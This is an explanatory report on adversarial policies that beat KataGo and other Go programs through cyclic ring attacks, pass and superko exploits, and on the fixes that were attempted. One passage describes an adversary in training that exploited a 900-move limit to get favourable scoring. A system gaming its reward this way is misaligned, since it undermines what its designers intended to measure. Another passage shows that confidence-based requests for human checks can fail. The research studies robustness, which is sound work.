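Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits and the adversary played White. The adversary's opening moves were poor. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10, and a strong human would have been happy with Black's position.

At move 20, the adversary began building a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by any normal assessment. Elsewhere it played mostly on the second and third lines, close to the edge, and KataGo took control of the centre. The researchers suspect that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it can ignore several moves there without obvious harm.

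The adversary used the small white group as bait, and KataGo surrounded it with black stones that linked up into a closed ring. The adversary started to surround the ring from the outside at move 74 and took more than 100 moves to finish. With white stones both inside and outside it, the ring could survive only by capturing some of them, connecting to other black stones or making two eyes.

At move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the saving move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that the ring could not escape. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not make up the loss.

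In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until just before the capture, often until the move before. The adversary's estimates are less extreme and change much more gradually. Anyone watching KataGo's win percentage would therefore get almost no warning of the capture.

The final scores show that the adversary depends almost entirely on capturing the ring. In the games listed on FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* page, where the patched KataGo used 4,096 visits, the adversary's wins were by between 47.5 and 133.5 points. Its two losses, when the capture failed, were by 155.5 and 231.5 points on a board with 361 intersections.

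The expert also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or a move later, but it let KataGo save the stones. This was partly because the adversary's search modelled KataGo as playing without search, and so failed to predict the defence. In the other six, KataGo captured some of the surrounding stones or connected the ring to another group. KataGo may not have recognised the danger, since a player with a big lead might make the same moves to tidy up the board.

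### How far more search helps

KataGo does better against the attack when it searches more. The expert took ten of KataGo's losses at 1,600 visits, found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won, and had it search more from there. It chose a correct move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000 visits.

These games came from an earlier adversary that had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The finished adversary sets deeper traps. In its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, it captured the ring an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves in games against a KataGo that searched less. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

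These five positions show that a thousand times more search is sometimes not enough, but they are too few to establish a failure rate. Anyone who used a billion-visit analysis to check KataGo's move in these positions would have approved a blunder.

### An adversary that beginners can beat

A member of Wang and colleagues' team who was new to Go played the cyclic adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The researchers also ran the adversary on the KGS server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu. That is a novice rank, since kyu ranks count down from around 30 for beginners to 1, just below the amateur dan ranks.

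The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points, which would rank it far above KataGo and every professional, but its results against people put it below most club players.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary, because it still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, and a better model of them might have helped. Wang and colleagues doubt it would have helped much, because their adversaries often do badly even against other KataGo networks. During training, for example, the pass adversary kept improving against the newest network while its win rate against an older, weaker one fell to about 22%.

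### Other Go programs

The researchers also tested the cyclic adversary on two other programs without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both programs ran at settings that the researchers expected to be superhuman. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it repeatedly failed to predict its opponents' moves.

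These rates are low, but a novice would normally never win such a game. In a discussion below the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers wrote that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human, then rated 3,828, would be rated about 3,250, which is good enough for the world's top 250. The researcher added that the adversary's wins came from the cyclic attack.

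David Wu had known of the underlying misjudgement for some time. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu writes that people first noticed it in about 2020 or 2021. He tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo, and all of them made the same mistake. The programs therefore probably share the weakness, and the adversary may have won few games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo because it was trained against a different opponent. But nobody had yet found a reliable way to exploit the mistake, and Wang and colleagues did not know about it until their adversary had found it.

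People knew of other weaknesses too. Many Go programs struggle with *ladders*, which beginners learn early. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and each side has only one sensible move at a time. Wu dealt with this by giving KataGo a separate, hand-written ladder calculation. Wang and colleagues' project grew out of a position that one of them had built by hand. Black can win it simply by reconnecting two groups whenever White threatens to separate them, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. Such a position would hardly ever arise in a real game, whereas the cyclic attack works from an empty board, without a fixed sequence of moves, and wins even against a program that searches heavily.

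### Winning without a computer

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* notes that he had no computer help while playing. Besides winning 14 of 15 games against the top program on KGS, he beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each at 100,000 visits a move. He gave the KGS program handicaps of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. With a nine-stone handicap, a professional would almost certainly beat any human or program.

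In the nine-stone game, Black's handicap stones surrounded Pelrine's bait from the start, which made it harder to establish, but he had it in place by move 38. By move 141, he had surrounded the ring, but his position had so many weak points that the program could easily have made the ring safe or captured some of his stones. It did neither, and it resigned after move 227. Pelrine could therefore win without playing perfectly, as long as he had enough skill to keep the surrounding stones connected and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

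*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes the method step by step. The player makes a small group that can just about live inside the program's territory, lets the program surround it, and loosely surrounds the program's stones in turn. The player then starts filling the liberties of the program's stones, even if a count suggests that this race is lost, because the program will often play elsewhere. The essay says this requires solid Go skills and estimates that Pelrine is 6 dan, very strong for an amateur. Weaker players may manage it too. According to RobertJasiek's thread, a 5-kyu player on another server had reported success two months earlier. Other people have used the attack to beat the programs FineArt, ELF OpenGo and Sai.

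### DeepMind's attack on a copy of AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues, a team mostly from DeepMind, attacked a different program in a similar way. They trained a search-based opponent against a fixed player and used that player's own policy to predict its replies. They first tested this method on two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The method found between 86% and more than 99% of the exploitability.

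It did worse in one larger poker test, where it found only 69% of the exploitability of a player that always calls. An older method with built-in poker knowledge found 99%. A learned attack can therefore miss much of a weakness even when the best response is simple.

In Go, the team attacked its own replica of AlphaZero. The attack succeeded no matter how much the replica searched, but it took longer to learn when the replica searched more. According to Wang and colleagues, a later version of the study reports that the attack won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% against the replica with 800 visits. They estimate that the replica with 800 visits is very strong and possibly superhuman, but much weaker than KataGo with 10 million visits.

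The exploit resembles the pass attack more than the cyclic one. The adversary avoids passing until the board is nearly full. AlphaZero then passes in a position its value network rates as a certain win, and it loses when the computer counts the score, though it would have won under human scoring.

Search does not reliably prevent the mistake. AlphaZero's policy network gives passing a very low probability, so the search hardly examines it until the end of the game. Then the value network's high estimate for passing leads the search to visit it many times. In one case the search lowered that estimate from 1.0 to 0.23, but AlphaZero still passed because it chooses the move with the most visits.

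In chess, the same method beat an early version of the team's program but not versions with more training. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues designed their curriculum to avoid this problem. The failed attack is weak evidence that chess programs are safer, especially because the one tested was far from the strongest available.

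Separate teams attacked separately trained programs, and both found that the program could evaluate a position as a certain win when it was about to lose, so the two projects support each other on this point. The work on AlphaZero found a different weakness, so it does not independently confirm the cyclic attack.

### Whether KataGo counts as superhuman

After Pelrine's wins, Stuart Russell, one of Wang's co-authors, told the Financial Times that people had been “far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines”. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* applies the same doubt to Go. It argues from match results that a program does not play better than every human if it loses 14 of 15 games to an amateur, and another game despite a nine-stone head start.

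In the discussion, several people objected that a computer had found the winning strategy, after more than a million games and a great deal of processing time. The essay's author compared this to ordinary preparation. If a chess player used a computer to find a flaw in Magnus Carlsen's favourite opening and then beat him with it, the player would get the credit. Pelrine had also learned a general strategy that he had to adapt to each new position, which people would call skill if a coach had taught it to him.

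One critic replied that at some point the computer is doing the playing, particularly if someone could question a simulation of Carlsen millions of times. The essay's author thought such a search would find flaws in Carlsen's play, but that only another top grandmaster could exploit them. By contrast, a novice-level program can exploit KataGo's flaw, which concerns whether a group of stones is safe, one of the first things a Go player learns.

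The case for calling KataGo superhuman starts with its strength in ordinary games. Nate Morse, a Go teacher interviewed by Lantz in August 2026, calls it "100% superhuman". He guesses that even a perfect player who did not know where KataGo goes wrong would gain no more than about seven points against it. Even Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone start to beat it.

Morse also thinks hunting for a player's mistakes is rather pointless, because every player makes some and KataGo can train on whatever people find. He says the ring attack no longer works, although FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that variants of it beat all three defences the researchers tested. He believes many other weaknesses exist, most of them harder for people to understand.

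Another argument on this side is that KataGo could not learn between games. A professional who lost a large ring of stones once would look out for the trick in the next game, while Pelrine could repeat it against the same fixed network. Nobody has played a million games against a copy of Shin that forgets each one, so nobody knows what weaknesses that would reveal. The comparison with Carlsen is untested too, since it relies on a guess that only a grandmaster could exploit his weaknesses.

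The difficulty of finding the attack is a weaker defence of KataGo, because the attack only had to be found once and a strong amateur can now learn it from a video. The fact that a human would have adapted is also little defence in practice, since people normally use programs whose networks stay fixed until the next update.

Much of the disagreement is about what "superhuman" means. KataGo has been superhuman for years in the sense of being stronger than the best people in ordinary games, and Pelrine's wins do not change that. But if the word means that no human can beat the program, KataGo was not superhuman in 2023, and success in ordinary games could not have shown that it was. The first meaning is more useful because people can test it by playing matches. Still, years of ordinary play had not exposed the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a sparring partner and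 analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had beaten it this way.

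## Why the Go programs misjudged encircling groups

David Wu, KataGo's developer, has given the most detailed explanation of why it loses large rings of stones. He thinks the network learned a shortcut for counting eyes and liberties that works for almost every group but fails when a long chain of stones closes into a ring. A general inability to tell whether a group is safe cannot explain these losses, because KataGo solves most life-and-death problems better than any professional.

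### Counting along a chain

The network that Wang and colleagues attacked is *convolutional*, a type best known from image recognition. At each of many steps, it combines the numbers for every point on the board with those for the eight points around it, so information moves only one point per step. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, explains that each layer of Leela Zero, a similar program, contains two such steps. With 40 layers, information can travel about 80 points. KataGo also shares some board-wide averages between points, but an average does not show which stones belong to which group.

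In a comment below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu describes a method that such a network could easily learn. Every stone passes a running total of liberties to the stones connected to it. If a stone touches one liberty and a total of three arrives from the east, it passes four on to the west. In symbols, the total that stone s passes to its neighbour t is

m(s→t) = ℓ(s) + Σ m(u→s), summed over the connected neighbours u of s other than t

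where ℓ(s) is the number of liberties that s touches. Adding ℓ(s) to all the totals that arrive at s gives a count for the whole group. If the group branches like a tree, each liberty reaches each stone by only one route, so the count is right, apart from a correction for liberties that touch several stones.

In a ring, the totals keep circulating and count the same liberties again on each lap. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has 3 liberties. After 40 steps, the totals have gone around twice in each direction, so a stone that touches no liberty itself has a count of 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12, four times the true number.

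The same mistake with eyes would be worse, because counting one eye twice makes a vulnerable group look permanently safe. Wu's tests suggest that the network misjudges eyes and liberties in the same way, and he expects the error with eyes to be easier to study. Eyes may also matter more in practice, because a hand-written routine already gives KataGo's network some liberty counts as input.

A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. Wu points out that human programmers often forget this too, so their code works on trees but fails on loops. The extra bookkeeping would use some of a network's capacity, be harder to learn, and seldom make a difference. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are common and the network can take in the whole shape in a few steps. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt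 occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional Go, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Even then, as Wu writes in luigi's forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, the ring is often alive anyway, so the shortcut gives the right answer by luck.

### Evidence for Wu's account

The strongest evidence comes from Wu's controlled changes to positions in which one group encloses another. KataGo misjudged positions where the enclosing stones formed a complete ring. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group trapped, the misjudgement disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or between it and the inner group.

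KataGo's predictions of who will own each point at the end of the game show which groups it expects to survive. In RobertJasiek's thread, Wu describes watching these predictions as he added a liberty, filled an eye or cut a connection. Across many positions, the large error appeared when he added the connection that closed the ring, but not when he made the other changes.

An older experiment supports the idea that information spreads step by step. Wu trained small networks with too few layers for information to cross the board. In a long chain with two eyes, these networks correctly predicted that the stones near the eyes would live, but their predictions were uncertain for stones in the same chain beyond a certain distance from the eyes.

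The account also explains why KataGo misjudges both its own rings and the adversary's. Players in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One* noticed that it sometimes failed to kill one of the adversary's rings. If the network overcounts rings, it should overrate both players' rings, and Wu replied that both errors come from the same missing concept.

These tests show that closing the ring causes the misjudgement, but they don't show that the network counts anything twice. A network might fail the same tests just because it was trained on too few dead rings. The essay's author doubted that Wu's explanation could be complete, because KataGo handles simpler problems in which a group shares liberties with stones inside it. Wu answered that those problems support his view because they contain no large ring. When RobertJasiek asked whether anyone had reverse-engineered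 the network, Wu replied, “Definitely it's not proven!” He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, which is that a convolutional network had too little data on rings.

FAR AI notes that KataGo and five other programs vulnerable to cyclic attacks all use convolutional networks. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a Go program on a transformer, which can directly combine information from distant points on the board, and found that it was vulnerable too, so convolution cannot be the whole cause. It may still contribute, since *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that mixing the two designs reduced the vulnerability.

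### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the misjudgement in the network's internal numbers, or *activations*. They took a position from a game between a team member and KataGo, and changed the colour of one stone to open the ring. The change altered the score by at most one point and did not affect the best move or the safety of any group, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

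Each layer of the network has 256 *channels*, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. The activations for the two positions were fairly similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the entire board. The same channels also differed in a pair of positions the researchers had built by hand, and less strongly in a pair where the ring was alive. As a control, the researchers made a similar small change in a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels showed nothing unusual.

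The team also compared the original network with a later version that had trained on ring positions. Mostly the same channels differed between the two, which suggests that the training specifically changed how the network handles rings.

The researchers caution that these channels may not be the root cause. The two networks began to diverge gradually after about layer 11 and differed markedly around layer 16 and especially layers 21 and 22, so the channels in layer 26 may only reflect an earlier error. The late divergence loosely fits Wu's account, because a count that advances two points per layer needs 20 layers to go once round a ring of 40 stones. But a network that recognised rings in some other way might also need many layers.

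Researchers could test whether the suspect channels cause the misjudgement by copying their activations from the broken ring into the network while it evaluates the complete ring. If the misjudgement disappeared, the channels would be part of its cause. Du used this method, called *activation patching*, to study how Leela Zero processes ladders. A defender's stone in the path of a ladder lets the chased group escape. Copying a single channel in the first five layers from a position with such a stone to one without it produced 79.9% of the stone's effect on the log probability the program assigned to the ladder move. Du did not test rings, and Wang and colleagues left interventions on their channels for future work.

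### Why self-play did not remove the error

Self-play corrects a mistake when the other side punishes it. But both sides use the same network, so they share its misjudgements. Suppose Black has a ring that White could kill, but the network rates it as safe. White doesn't attack the ring and Black doesn't defend it, so it is still on the board when the game ends, and the Tromp–Taylor rules count it as alive. If Black wins as a result, training moves the network's estimate further towards a Black win, which reinforces the error.

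The correction can be weak. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 of a million self-play games contain a large ring, that White could capture the ring in 250 of them, and that White happens to find the capture in 25. The network is then trained on 25 games that contradict its shortcut and 975 that appear to support it.

These positions are also rare because reaching them takes moves that look bad. A player that shares KataGo's judgement would rate the adversary's slow encirclement of the ring as wasted moves.

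Even when a ring does appear, the network has to learn backwards from the capture, first recognising that a ring is lost one move before its capture, then two moves before, and so on. In the Online Go Server thread, Wu describes seeing this after he began starting a small share of self-play games from ring positions. Successive networks learned the simplest facts about rings first and only later the moves that lead up to them. Ordinary self-play rarely provided enough examples for this learning to start.

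Some researchers who study multi-player systems consider the failure of simple self-play a standard result. The idealised versions of self-play that provably become unexploitable look for the best possible reply to the strategies used so far, whereas KataGo's training makes only the improvements that its own search suggests, and that search relies on the faulty network. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because playing only against an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. This is compatible with Wu's account, since the network's design may explain why it learned this particular shortcut, and self-play may explain why training did not correct it.

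### Why searching deeper helps only partly

A search could discover the danger by following the attack until the ring is captured. But the policy network gives the attacker's important moves low probabilities, so the search reaches them late. Even then, the value network usually still rates the ring as safe, so the search tends not to follow that line further.

Each such move multiplies the difficulty. Suppose, as a simplification, that each killing move receives 2% of the visits at its position until the capture is in view. Of ten million visits, about 80 would get past three killing moves and one or two past four. This is why the finished adversary's deeper traps work against such large searches.

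Wang and colleagues also tested six positions with shallower traps, in which KataGo lost its ring three moves after its last chance to save the game. KataGo chose a correct move in none of them with 5,000 visits, in two with 50,000 and in five with 500,000. In the remaining position, it failed with a million visits but succeeded with 2.5 million. Because the positions were fixed, KataGo's better results with more search can't be explained by it merely building fewer rings.

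A better network makes the same search far more effective. Wu compared two versions of KataGo that had both trained on rings for some time. The older one took about 5,000 visits to find a correct move, and the newer one took about 500. Both rated the move as good after visiting it only a few times, so most of the search took place before they first tried it. A network that hasn't trained on rings may face this delay at several moves in a row, and Wu says that ten million visits might then be too few.

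### KataGo's confidence as a warning

KataGo's win percentage comes from the same value network that misjudges the ring, so it typically stays above 99% until just before the capture, when the ring has usually been beyond saving for several moves.

Wang and colleagues measured the error in KataGo's win forecasts with *cross-entropy*, which penalises a forecast by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual result. The penalty for a 50% forecast is 0.69, while the penalty for a 99% forecast is 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's penalty stayed high for most of the game and came close to its level in self-play only about 40 to 50 moves from the end. In one game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning swung wildly between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss. Such swings might serve as a warning, although in this game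 they came very late.

A program's estimates of its chance of winning can be accurate on average but badly wrong during an attack. Suppose KataGo wins 99% of the ordinary games in which it estimates a 99% chance, but only 2.7% of games against the adversary, which was its actual win rate at 4,096 visits. If one game in a thousand is an attack, KataGo still wins 98.9% of the games overall, so someone who checked the estimates over all games would hardly notice a problem.

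Requesting human help only when the program's confidence is low would fail here, because KataGo's confidence is high while it is making the mistake. Low confidence is still a good reason to check a move. The steadier estimates from the adversary's network, which was trained on such games, suggest that the position contained usable signs of danger, but that detecting them required different training.

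### Who knew about the weakness

Players and developers had noticed part of the problem well before the attack. Wu says that programs of this type were already known to misjudge *two-headed dragons*, large ring-shaped groups kept alive by eyes that would not count in an ordinary group. By 2021 he had found the error in every program he tested on ring positions. As far as Wang and colleagues know, their adversary was the first to exploit it.

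Knowing that a program misjudges a position is different from knowing that an opponent can force the position to arise. The chance of losing a game this way is

P(loss) = P(a vulnerable ring arises) × P(KataGo fails to save it, given that it arises)

Wu's tests showed that the second factor could be high, but the first seemed tiny because large rings whose survival is in doubt appear in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games. Anyone who multiplied the two would have expected the problem to be rare and minor.

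The adversary showed that an opponent could make the first factor large. Even in the ten adversary losses that the team's expert examined, the adversary had got KataGo to build a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. KataGo's misjudgement helped, since a program that rates rings as safe has no reason to avoid forming one.

People copied the idea within weeks of the winning games becoming public. In late 2022, members of the Online Go Server forum worked out from the game records that they had to surround the ring from inside and outside. One member captured a large group from KataGo but still lost the game. Another then beat a version of KataGo that used 50 visits a move.

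## Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began to repair the program in December 2022, after Wang and colleagues told the project about the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Wang's, tested Wu's repair and two of their own by training new adversaries against each repaired program. The two repairs that used extra training largely stopped the original attack, but every repaired program lost to a new adversary, usually after building another ring.

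### Three standards for a repaired program

Nobody expects a repaired program to play perfectly, so Tseng and colleagues needed a more modest standard. They define three.

A program is *human-robust* if a person would not have avoided its worst failures. More exactly, it is not human-robust if an all-knowing observer could hand some of its decisions to a player with ordinary skill and no hindsight, and that player would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. In Go, that means a win instead of a loss.

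The definition needs the observer because a player who had to choose when to step in would need to know in advance where KataGo goes wrong. The word "intentionally" excludes habits that protect a player by accident. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves but may also remove the bait in a cyclic attack, a protection they would lose as soon as they learned to play better.

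*Training-compute robustness* measures how much an attack costs. For a program π that uses a fixed amount of computation per move, it is

R(π, p) = the least training computation that produces an adversary winning at least a share 1 − p of its games against π

The adversary must use no more computation per move than π. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on R. For p = 0.5, R is at most the compute used to train π, because a copy of π would win half its games against the original. Tseng and colleagues therefore also express an attack's training compute as a share of the victim's.

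*Inference-compute robustness* is the rate at which a program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. For comparison, the researchers measure how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself whose search is fixed at 512 visits. If the program needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat this copy, it is poor at using search to correct its mistakes.

### Training on hand-made positions

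Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions modelled on the adversary's games. Go players online found other kinds of ring, and as Wu added positions containing them, the share of these games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The original adversary could no longer beat the retrained networks, but this shows only that KataGo can handle an attack it has already trained on. An *adaptive attack*, in which the adversary trains again against the repaired program, is a harder test. Wang and colleagues continued to train their adversary (*fine-tuning*) against the May 2023 network, and it then won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

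Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, which had received more than twice as much training on rings. A fine-tuned adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to the training data, and by May 2024 the same adversary won only 3% at 4,096 visits. The researchers then trained the May 2023 adversary against the new network for 293 V100 GPU-days. It used a larger, more oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

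This last adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, although it had not trained against that network. The earlier adversary, which had, won only 27% after almost four times as much fine-tuning, so its result understated the network's vulnerability. The researchers suspect that the earlier adversary had settled by chance on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve.

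None of these networks is human-robust. In the cyclic attacks, KataGo could have avoided losing by capturing the small group inside the ring, which has few liberties and cannot be defended. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur would almost always do this. Their Go expert also learned to carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

### The gift attack

The researchers trained another adversary against the December 2023 network, starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. They hoped this would encourage it to explore, and it found a different weakness. It won 91% of games when the network used 512 visits, although the researchers estimate that the network is superhuman at 64. Training the adversary took 6% as much compute as training the network.

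The attack relies on *positional superko*, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. Suppose KataGo, playing White, has a single stone next to an empty point. It adds a second stone there, and Black captures both with one stone. White would normally take that stone back, but the rule forbids it because doing so would leave one white stone where it stood before and the rest of the board unchanged. The adversary arranges the position so that capturing the two stones brings one of its dead groups back to life.

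Sacrificing these two stones would gain KataGo nothing even if White could recapture, and a person would simply connect them safely. KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks forbidden moves, but Wu found that the network's raw predictions did not change with the superko rule. The rule almost never affects the best move, and similar shapes often occur in ordinary games without causing harm. Wu's best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless everywhere.

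The danger is only two or three moves away, so search finds it much sooner than it finds a doomed ring, and the adversary's win rate drops quickly as visits increase. Training on positions from the attack also helped. After Wu added them, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. By the 3/n rule, its true win rate there is probably below 1.5%.

The researchers had to intervene in the adversary's training to find the attack. Partway through, the adversary learned to drag games out with repeated captures until they reached a limit of 900 moves, when the computer scored the unfinished position. Counting these games as losses cut the share that reached the limit from 59% to 22%. The adversary stopped only when the researchers gave such games a lower reward than an ordinary loss.

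### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only the rings of stones that somebody has thought of. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried to automate the repair, starting from the undefended 2022 KataGo network. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

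After each round, KataGo beat the adversary it had just trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and also beat the earlier ones. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries played weakly apart from their one trick. The ninth adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

All nine adversaries captured rings. They differed mainly in the group they placed inside the ring, which was very large in the second round and a compact diamond in the ninth. A person can defend against all nine in the same way, but training KataGo against one version did not reliably prepare it for the next.

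The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly once KataGo used 16 visits or more. But the ninth adversary beat the networks from all the earlier rounds, even at 4,096 visits. Those networks probably had the weakness all along, and the earlier adversaries had not learned to exploit it well. If the researchers had stopped after round five, six or eight, they might have concluded that the repair had worked.

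A real attacker would not have the intermediate networks, so the team also trained a separate adversary against the final network. This adversary leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture while it surrounds a long ring of KataGo's stones, then threatens to cut the ring at a narrow link. KataGo protects the link when it should capture something, and loses the whole ring. The adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended network. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training did not help. More search protects KataGo much less well against the ninth adversary.

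The repair may also have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of games against the final defended one, a lead of about 115 Elo points. The researchers had switched off several features of KataGo's normal training for simplicity, so the work on rings may not explain all of the lost strength.

### Changing the network

If Wu is right that convolutional networks miscount around a ring, another design might do better. Tseng and colleagues trained a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly, using only games it played against itself. It was weaker than a convolutional network given the same computation, but they estimate that it reaches the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

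The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore cannot be the only cause of the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. The program also seems to have repeated earlier programs' mistakes in a complicated corner opening, according to FAR AI. Wu had fixed that problem in KataGo with hand-made positions.

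A network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks has given better results in a less demanding test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* introduces ResTNet, which alternates the two types. The version for full-sized Go has seven convolutional and three transformer blocks, while the baseline has ten convolutional blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong human players.

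The researchers took 24 openings from games in which the original adversary had attacked KataGo, each with a ring already on the board, and played each opening 30 times. The adversary succeeded in 70.4% of games against the baseline and 23.9% against ResTNet. ResTNet also predicted more accurately which stones would survive.

The reported margins of error, about three percentage points, are calculated as if the 720 games were independent. Thirty games from one opening are likely to go similarly, so the true uncertainty is larger, but probably not by enough to explain a 46-point gap. A more serious limitation is that the adversary had trained against KataGo and did not adapt to ResTNet. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked fairly safe until an adversary trained against it. Because every game began with a ring, the test also does not show how easily an opponent could lure ResTNet into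 forming one.

The baseline failed too, even though it learned from human games, so self-play cannot be the only cause of the weakness either. Endangered rings of stones are rare in both human games and self-play, and that rarity may matter more than the design of the network or the source of the games.

### Where KataGo stands in 2026

In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". Rings vary in size, in their eyes and liberties, and in the groups they are fighting, and these features combine in too many ways to cover by hand. Even if only ten yes-or-no features mattered, there would be 1,024 kinds of ring. The network seems to need examples of most kinds, whereas a person can usually apply the idea to all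 of them after seeing a few.

KataGo has become much stronger since Tseng and colleagues' tests. Its training site lists a large new network from April 2026, which the project then began using for self-play. Around the end of July, the project released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that these networks give significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. Transformers are therefore no longer the weaker choice for Go that they were in Tseng and colleagues' experiment.

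Neither source reports a test against an adversary. The training site bases its ratings on about two million games between KataGo networks, none of which is built to exploit a blind spot. The new networks may handle rings better, because they are stronger and have probably learned from data that include Wu's positions. But apparently no one has published an adaptive attack on any KataGo network released after May 2024, so nobody can say how the new networks would do against one.

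### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

The table compares the main attacks using figures from Tseng and colleagues. They estimate that the original attack took 10% as much compute as training its victim, KataGo. This is lower than Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training took more compute. The figure for each adversary includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

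| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo May 2024 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
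| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% mostly reflects how little training the transformer had received. Fine-tuning the adversary against it took about 410 V100 days, while training the transformer took 563.

The repairs made KataGo harder to attack. According to *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the work, the new attacks took more computing power than an attack on an undefended KataGo and won less often when KataGo searched heavily. The undefended network still lost 72% of its games at ten million visits, while the repaired networks did better with far less search.

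The increase in compute needed for an attack is less impressive when the attacker can start from a published adversary. The attack on the May 2024 network needed only 293 V100 days of new training, about a seventh of the compute used for the original attack. As a share of the compute used to train the victim, its total was no higher than the original attack's.

Training a program to stop a known attack takes much less compute than finding the attack. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 V100 days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The defender's apparent advantage is limited because it could learn to stop each attack only after somebody had found it, and because an attacker needs just one variant that works.

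Tseng and colleagues draw two suggestions from this imbalance. Finding attacks with less compute would let a defender train against many more of them, and better learning methods would let KataGo generalise from the attacks it trains on. Their results suggest that the second matters more, because after nine rounds of training against ring attacks, the network still could not handle a new kind.

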